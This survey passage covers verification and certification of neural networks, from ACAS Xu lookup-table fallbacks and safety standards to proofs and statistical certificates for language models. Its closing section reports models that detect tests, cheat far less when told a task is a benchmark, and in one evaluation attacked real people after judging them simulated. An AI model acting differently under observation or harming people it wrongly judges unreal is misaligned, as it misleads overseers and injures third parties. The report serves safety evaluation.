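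The system can measure the share of unverified inputs by checking each input against the list of verified boxes. If developers expect 50 unverified inputs per 1,000 and the system counts 100, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the count doesn't change if inputs shift only within the unverified part, for example from light fog to dense fog. Detecting that kind of shift requires another measurement, such as a monitor that compares neuron values with their range in training.

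The network can also cause a shift in its inputs, because a controller's actions determine which inputs it receives next. A retrained network may therefore encounter different situations even if its surroundings have not changed, and developers then have to measure V again with the complete system. In the extreme case, an attacker can choose the inputs, and all of them may come from the unverified part.

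The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) includes such monitoring in its guidance on machine learning. Under this guidance, developers should specify how the system will monitor its operational design domain and detect inputs unlike those it was designed for. They should also check recorded data for gradual changes in the environment.

### Using a fallback on unverified inputs

Tests become impractical when the permitted failure rate is very low. If a system may fail only once in a billion inputs, it must still pass 150 million tests when V is 0.95. A system that recognises unverified inputs can avoid this testing by sending them to a fallback, such as a slower program, a human operator or an emergency stop.

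If the fallback fails on a share r of the inputs it receives, the overall limit becomes (1 − V)r. If the fallback always satisfies the property, the limit is zero for any V. V then determines how often the fallback runs, and a shift towards unverified inputs makes the system slower or more cautious rather than less safe.

This arrangement requires a quick way to tell whether an input is verified. Checking a box takes two comparisons per input variable, but a long list of boxes can still slow the system down. The check also relies on accurate sensors. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the system may look up the wrong box and use the network's output for an input that has not been verified.

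### Verification-guided shielding

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to networks that steer robots. The fallback is a shield, a program that checks each proposed action against formal safety rules and replaces any action that would break them.

In the Particle World benchmark, an agent has to reach a target on a flat surface without hitting obstacles. The five best networks had no collisions in 100 random trials, but a verifier found unsafe inputs for all five. Both results can hold because 100 passing trials rule out only failure rates above about 3% at 95% confidence. A separate measurement gave collision rates of 0.21% to 0.62%.

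A shield prevented all collisions, but running it before every action made the system 31 to 40 times slower. Most of that time was wasted, because the shield changed only 5% to 11% of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore run it only where the network might be unsafe:

1. The sampling tool ε-ProVe splits the input space into boxes that appear safe and boxes that appear unsafe.
2. The verifier Marabou checks every box that appears safe. If it finds a counterexample, the box joins the unsafe list.
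3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe boxes into fewer, larger ones. Particle World had about 60,000 on average, and searching such a long list before each action would cancel much of the saving. The merged boxes may include some safe inputs, which costs time but does not weaken the guarantee.
4. A solver converts the remaining boxes into a shorter logical formula.
5. Before each action, the system checks whether the current input is in the unsafe part and runs the shield only if it is.

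The timings leave out the fourth step because the formula was slightly slower to check than the list of boxes. To preserve the guarantee, any box that Marabou cannot decide must also go on the unsafe list.

In the second benchmark, Mapless Navigation, a robot must find its way through an unknown area using only its own sensors. The table shows the range over five networks for each benchmark. The time saved is calculated from the slowdowns.

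| | Particle World | Mapless Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown with the shield always on | 31.1 to 40.0 times | 4.4 to 4.8 times |
| Share of actions for which the shield runs | 28.6% to 44.5% | 1.3% to 61.7% |
| Slowdown with the shield only where needed | 13.1 to 21.5 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |
| Time saved | 41% to 65% | 20% to 67% |

Corsi and colleagues report a saving of 71% for one of the navigation networks, but that network's slowdown factors of 4.5 and 1.6 imply 64%. Preparing the boxes for Particle World took 1.4 to 2.3 hours of verification per network on a computing cluster, plus a few minutes for the other steps. Developers have to do this only once per network.

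For Mapless Navigation, the researchers skipped the second step to save time, so the results do not demonstrate a formal guarantee. This means the shield is off in boxes that have only ε-ProVe's statistical guarantee.

In Particle World, the guarantee is formal, but the shield runs more often than necessary. It runs for 29% to 45% of actions, although it had to change at most 11% of actions when it was always on. Smaller unsafe boxes would avoid some of these calls but make the list of boxes longer. A shield also requires a model of how the robot and its surroundings behave, and rules that people can write in formal logic. It guarantees that the replacement action is safe under those rules, but not that it is the best available.

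### A lookup table as the fallback for ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu already has a trusted fallback, the lookup table that developers wanted to replace with networks. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposes keeping the parts of the table where a verifier cannot prove that the network agrees with it.

The input space is divided into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries. In each box, the network may give only advisories that the table gives at one of the corners. DeepPoly first checked all the boxes in about 15 minutes. Two slower solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then worked on the undecided ones for 48 to 63 hours. The boxes that still lacked a proof were listed, and in flight a check module uses the table for those boxes and the network for all others.

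In 87% of the boxes, the table has only one possible advisory, so a proof means the network gives that advisory throughout the box. In the other boxes, the network may give any of the corner advisories, so it can switch advisories at a different point from the table.

The study simplifies the problem by fixing the speeds of both aircraft and assuming that they have already lost vertical separation, which leaves 304,000 boxes. With varying speeds there would be about 36.8 million. Damour and colleagues chose speeds they consider the worst case "most of the time", so the proofs do not strictly cover other speeds.

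In the two best versions reported in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the networks agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of its entries and took up 122 and 218 megabytes. The stored parts of the table needed only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The 122-megabyte figure is puzzling, because a network with six hidden layers of 50 units has about 13,300 parameters, so even 45 such networks would need only 2.4 megabytes in single precision.

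### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center built a similar design for two simplified open-source systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. They run the networks on every entry of the original tables, rather than proving anything about boxes, and store the correct advisory wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system rounds each input to the nearest grid point, so there are few enough possible inputs to test them all.

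| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points, all networks | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point. It needs less than 0.05 milliseconds per advisory on an ordinary processor, and the aircraft needs only one advisory per second. The guarantee covers only the grid points, so the advisory for the nearest one may not be right for the aircraft's exact position. The original systems interpolated between neighbouring table entries, so they may give a different advisory at that position. The guarantee also depends on the onboard computer rounding its calculations in the same way as the computer that ran the check, at least where two advisories have almost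 equal scores.

Christensen and colleagues describe the sizes as a large reduction from the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table requires, but HCAS and VCAS cover far fewer situations than that table. An array with one byte per grid point could store all their advisories in 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, less than the new systems need. A more compact format would shrink the VCAS system to an estimated 20 MiB, but an array with half a byte per point would take only 17.4 MiB. The approach may save memory on the full ACAS Xu, where a single part of the table could have 1.2 billion entries, but these experiments do not show that it does. Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a real system.

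### High agreement where little is at stake

An average agreement of 95% or more can hide poor results in dangerous encounters. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks with the lookup table. The networks agreed with the table on 92% to 99% of entries where it advises "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of entries where it advises a turn. A fallback that corrected these errors would have to supply 30% to 43% of the turn advisories.

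V can be misleading in the same way. Aircraft rarely need to avoid one another, so V could be 0.99 even if the verified region leaves out every dangerous encounter. Developers should also calculate V and the failure limit for dangerous encounters alone.

Boniol and colleagues avoid approximation by storing the table as a binary decision diagram, a graph that finds the advisory by checking one bit of the input at a time and stores identical branches only once. The order of the bits greatly affects the diagram's size; for one of the five tables, a better order reduced it from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The diagram matches the table exactly, so it needs neither a network nor a fallback. This works because ACAS Xu already has a complete table of correct answers, which an image classifier lacks.

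### What safety standards require

Neither ISO 21448, AMLAS nor EASA's current guidance sets a share of the input space that developers have to verify.

ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a camera system overlooking a pedestrian in low sun. It divides driving scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and hazardous or not. Developers must make known hazardous scenarios safe and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. They set the criteria for acceptable risk and the validation targets themselves.

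These groups correspond only loosely to a verifier's results. A counterexample may reveal a hazardous scenario, and an undecided region may contain others that are still unknown. But a verified region is safe only with respect to the property checked, and a scenario may involve something the network's inputs do not represent.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (University of York, 2021) describes how to build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its verification log records how the team checked the network and kept the verification data separate from the development data. For a combined limit, the log could also state V, the distribution behind it, the verifier and arithmetic used, and the number of independent tests. The acceptable level of risk comes from outside AMLAS, for example from regulations,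 the performance of an existing system or experts in the field.

EASA's guidance of March 2024, which comes closest to a coverage requirement, calls for test data to cover the whole operational design domain with "the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, point out that the guidance does not explain how to demonstrate this level. They propose dividing the domain into cells, removing those that are physically impossible or not critical to safety, and requiring at least one test in each of the others. For VCAS, this removed about 60% of the cells, including those where two aircraft are far apart in altitude and will pass each other a second later, so they cannot collide.

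Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that covering a cell does not guarantee correct behaviour in it. The 99.65% for HCAS, by contrast, is the share of grid points where the networks are correct. A required percentage would therefore mean little unless the regulator also specified what to count.

The aviation rules were still in development in late 2026. EASA (2026) lists two recent proposals in a paper for a conference that September. One, from November 2025, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a further proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to each area of aviation. The other proposal in the paper, published in June 2026, updates the 2024 guidance to add reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems. EASA accepted comments on it until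 12 August (EASA, 2026).

A separate standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to explain how to develop and check aircraft systems that use machine learning. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has worked on it since 2019. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) based a certification argument for ACAS Xu on an early draft, and warned that parts of it might have to change. In August 2025, the two organisations were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming that August. EUROCAE plans to publish a supporting report in June 2027.

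## Regions of prompts and internal states in language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, and gives a score to every token that could come next. Boxes and balls do not carry over directly to text, because a word cannot change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. Researchers instead use lists of permitted word changes, balls around the numbers that represent each token, distributions of prompts, and sets of internal states.

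### Word substitutions and embedding balls

*S-GBT* (2026) gives a common definition for text classifiers. Each word wᵢ of a sentence has a set S(wᵢ) of permitted substitutes, and the region contains every sentence w′₁ … w′_N in which

w′ᵢ ∈ S(wᵢ) ∪ {wᵢ}

for each position i. The property requires the classifier to give all of these sentences the correct label.

If each word in a ten-word sentence has five possible substitutes, each position has six choices and the region contains 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 sentences. A computer that tests 1,000 sentences a second would take about 17 hours to test them all. For 30 words, the region has about 2 × 10²³ sentences, and the same computer would take seven trillion years. If at most two of the ten words may change, the region shrinks to 1,176 sentences, including the original.

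The substitutes usually come from the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent words. *S-GBT* uses a word's nearest neighbours within a certain distance. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar contexts and can have similar embeddings, so the substitutes for "wonderful" might include "terrible", and a changed label would then be correct. *CluCERT* (2025) adds substitutes from WordNet, a dictionary of word relations, and uses a language model to compare each changed sentence with the original.

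A ball in embedding space is easier for a verifier to handle because embedding values can vary continuously, as pixels do. However, the ball may contain no real word other than the original. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) let every number in every token's embedding vary by 0.001 to 0.002. This is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region contains only the original text, and a proof for it does not cover changing even one word.

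*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) looks for the largest radius at which a classifier remains robust. It suggests that the result can relieve concern about synonym attacks, but this holds only for synonyms whose embeddings lie within that radius.

Zhang and colleagues also built a region from five paraphrases with the same number of tokens. It contains all five and every weighted average of them, and extends up to 3,500 times as far as the small ball. As in the small ball, almost none of its points correspond to text, so a network may fail somewhere in the region without failing on any sentence.

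### Proofs for transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks that rely on attention. For each token, an attention head computes a score for every token it can look at, by multiplying two lists of numbers, one derived from each of the two tokens. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head mixes information from the tokens in these proportions.

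Attention is hard to bound because it multiplies quantities that both vary. Suppose a number q lies between −1 and 1. Then q × q lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic treats the two factors as unrelated and gives −1 to 1. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020), Shi, Zhang and colleagues developed the first robustness verifier for transformers, with much tighter bounds than interval arithmetic. In sentiment analysis, their bounds also reflected how important each word was.

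Zhang and colleagues keep the products exact and use the fact that the weights add up to 1. For example, a verifier might find that the first of three weights is between 0.5 and 0.7, the second between 0.2 and 0.5, and the third between 0.1 and 0.3. Because the first weight is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.1, the second can be at most 0.4. The first token therefore always has the highest weight, although the separate limits would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

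The table shows how often they certified that, throughout an embedding ball, a head keeps its highest weight on the same token or a model keeps the same output. The last column shows how often a search for counterexamples found none. This is roughly the highest rate a verifier could achieve.

| Model and property | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, attention in second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
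| GPT-2 small, attention in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
| GPT-2 small, attention in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment label | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 small, next token among 20 candidates | 0.002 | 90.0% | 90.0% |

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. The medium model took about 45 minutes per sample. The last row compares only the top 20 candidates for the small model's next token. When the researchers included the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, they certified 20 of 50 cases (40%).

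For these pretrained models, only the first-layer results are strict proofs. For deeper layers, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues have a guaranteed limit on this error, but they instead used an estimate from samples, multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. On a small four-layer model, the estimate was at most 1.33% of the guaranteed limit, so a strict proof would need an allowance at least 75 times as large as the estimate. A search of 450 cases found no wrong certificate, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that none exist.

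Researchers can still use the first-layer proofs to correct claims about how a model works. Earlier work had identified two heads in GPT-2 small as detecting repeated names. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, Zhang and colleagues certified one head on every prompt at a radius of 0.0005, but the other on only one. The second head may still be stable on the other 59, since a failed proof is not a counterexample. But even on the unchanged prompts, it gave its highest weight to the expected token in only 36 of the 60 cases.

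### Compact proofs from interpretability

An explanation of how a network works can also shorten a proof about its behaviour. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on transformers with one attention layer, whose task was to output the largest of K numbers. They aimed to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy over all inputs, not only those near an example.

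The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. For inputs of four numbers from 0 to 63, this takes 64⁴, or about 17 million, runs. Suppose researchers understand that the network gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the one with the most weight. They can then check how much more weight the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, check the copying for each number, and combine the worst cases. This needs far less computation, but the guaranteed accuracy may be lower than the true accuracy because the worst cases may never occur together.

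The verifier program checks a proof of this kind against the weights, so the proof is valid even if the explanation behind it is poor. A poor explanation only leads to a weak limit or a long proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, since faithful explanations lead to tighter limits with less computation.

The main obstacle is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A real network follows its explanation only approximately, and the remaining deviations have no pattern that a proof could use. A proof must therefore cover the case where they all push the output in the wrong direction, although in practice many would cancel out. The networks in the study also lacked layer normalisation and the feed-forward layers between attention layers, both of which are standard in language models. Gross and colleagues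 suggest that future work could estimate the typical effect of the errors instead of assuming the worst case, but the result would no longer be guaranteed.

### Certificates from sampled prompts

For larger models, researchers mostly use statistical certificates. They define a distribution of prompts, draw a sample, score the answers and calculate a confidence interval. *Lumos* (2025) includes an example about medicines:

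1. Draw a drug from PrimeKG, a database that links drugs and diseases.
2. Draw a disease that the drug treats, and another for which doctors should not prescribe it.
3. Ask the model which drug treats the first disease and is unsuitable for the second.
4. Add background text from the database and four options in random order. The three wrong options must not include any other drug that fits both conditions.
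5. Count the answer as correct if the model chooses the original drug.

If the model answers 200 of 250 such questions correctly, the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 74.5% to 84.8%. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many questions. As with the zero-failure bound, the calculation does not depend on the model's size.

The interval applies only to questions that this procedure can produce, so it does not cover questions in which patients describe symptoms in their own words. If the procedure draws every drug with equal probability, a drug that millions of people take counts as much as one that hardly anyone uses.

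An attacker would not draw prompts at random. To cover an attacker's choice, developers can adapt randomized smoothing to text, by classifying many copies of a prompt from which they have removed random tokens. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps ten, and an attacker may replace any five tokens. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is

(90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.584

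so the attacker can influence at most 41.6% of the copies. With two classes, "safe" and "harmful", the result cannot change if the winning class has more than 91.6% of the votes. This covers about 2 × 10³¹ prompts if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, far more than anyone could test.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses this kind of certificate against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. Keeping more tokens in each copy of the prompt gives the classifier more context, but makes each copy more likely to contain the attacker's words. If each copy keeps every token, no certificate is possible. As with images, the guarantee applies only to the vote across the copies, and a prompt that the attacker has completely rewritten is outside the region.

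### Outputs too rare to sample

Some outputs are so harmful that a rate of one in a billion would be too high for a model with a billion users. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways to estimate such low rates. They estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would choose a particular token next. The prompts came from eight simple distributions in which each token is drawn independently, such as random English words.

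The test tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, measured with 4.3 billion runs per model and distribution. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once under plain sampling.

Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce the token, then corrects for the search using the weights p(x)/q(x) from the section on directed testing. One version uses gradients to choose, at each position, prompt tokens that help produce the output more often. It treats the positions separately, so it would miss an output that occurs only if the last two tokens are identical. A second version changes one token at a time in a random walk and can find such combinations.

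Activation extrapolation records the model's internal values, called activations, on ordinary prompts and estimates how often they would reach the range that produces the token. It can do this without finding a single prompt that produces the token. Wu and Hilton's best version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

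Suppose the model outputs the token only if both parts are unusually large, and each is large in one prompt out of 10,000. The sample contains six or seven large values of each part, so about 43 of the artificial combinations produce the token and the estimate is 10⁻⁸. That estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but the true probability is zero if the model never makes both large at once. QLD chooses uncorrelated parts, but they can still depend on each other.

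In the experiments, both versions of importance sampling did better than QLD, and all three methods did better than plain sampling. The version that treats positions separately did better on smaller models, while the version that uses a random walk did better on larger ones.

Activation extrapolation could still be necessary when nobody can find a successful prompt. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input into 256 seemingly random bits. Finding an input for a given output is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate zero. Treating the bits as random gives the right probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

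How the estimates are scored also affects which method looks best. Wu and Hilton's score penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high, and it is undefined for an estimate of zero. They therefore adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a user would not have those probabilities, and propose a score that is also defined for an estimate of zero.

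They also apply multilevel splitting, the method Webb and colleagues used on images, to activations. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting did better than the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. The new method draws activations from a distribution fitted to recorded ones, so the accuracy of its estimates is limited by how well that distribution fits.

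All of these results concern single tokens. The behaviour that worries developers usually involves long texts or a series of actions.

### Searching internal states instead of prompts

Developers often try to remove bad behaviour by adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that cause it and train the model on them. This fails if they cannot produce an input that triggers the behaviour. For example, a model might misbehave only when its input contains convincing evidence that it is in real use, such as news from a future year, which no tester can write today.

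The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger therefore proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the search does not have to produce a real input. Testers can, for example, look for internal states that cause the bad behaviour. They may be unable to write the future news, but they might find the activations with which the model would represent being in real use. Wu and Hilton point out that latent adversarial training, which changes activations directly, can work even when searching over inputs is too hard.

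The main objection is that almost all the internal states a search could reach correspond to no input. There are only finitely many texts of a given length, so the states they produce fill no volume in the space of activations. Training a model to behave well in impossible states may waste effort or damage useful abilities. It is also hard to judge an action without the input that led to it, since deleting a file, for example, could be harmful or could be what the user asked for.

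A proof would still be valid if the region included impossible states, as long as it also contained all the states that real inputs can produce. But a proof attempt may fail because of a state that never occurs, as with DeepG's regions for rotated digits.

A smaller region reduces these false alarms. Parulekar and Liu's sampler, for example, tends to stay near typical activations. But the state that matters most for safety may be unlike any recorded during testing, so a region based on recorded states could leave it out.

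### Models that recognise tests

Every statistical limit assumes that the model treats a test prompt like the same kind of prompt in use. Recent models often detect that they are being tested. If they then behave differently, developers depend more on monitoring them in use, typically by having another AI model review their actions and written reasoning. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties this monitoring relies on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026).

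A model noticing that it is being tested is harmless if this does not change what it does. In Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this audit and criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

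A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, a version of the same model, a task that tempts it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. A tester who saw only the 7% would underestimate the rate without that line by a factor of almost five. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

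More tests of the same kind do not solve this problem. Suppose 10% of the prompts in use look like tests to the model, and it passes 1,379 random tests. With 99.9% confidence, it fails on less than 0.5% of the prompts that look like tests. The tests place no limit on the other 90%, so the overall limit is

0.1 × 0.005 + 0.9 = 0.9005

or about 90%. This is a form of distribution shift, but the monitors described in the previous section may miss it, because the difference can lie in small cues that the testers do not know about.

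Models can also mistake real situations for tests. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

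A language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Testers can reduce this problem by drawing prompts from recorded use and by running the same task with and without signs of a test. They can then report the difference in results alongside the failure rate, although they can only vary the signs they know of. A proof would hold for every prompt in its region, whether or not the prompt looked like a test, but strict proofs so far exist only for much smaller models.
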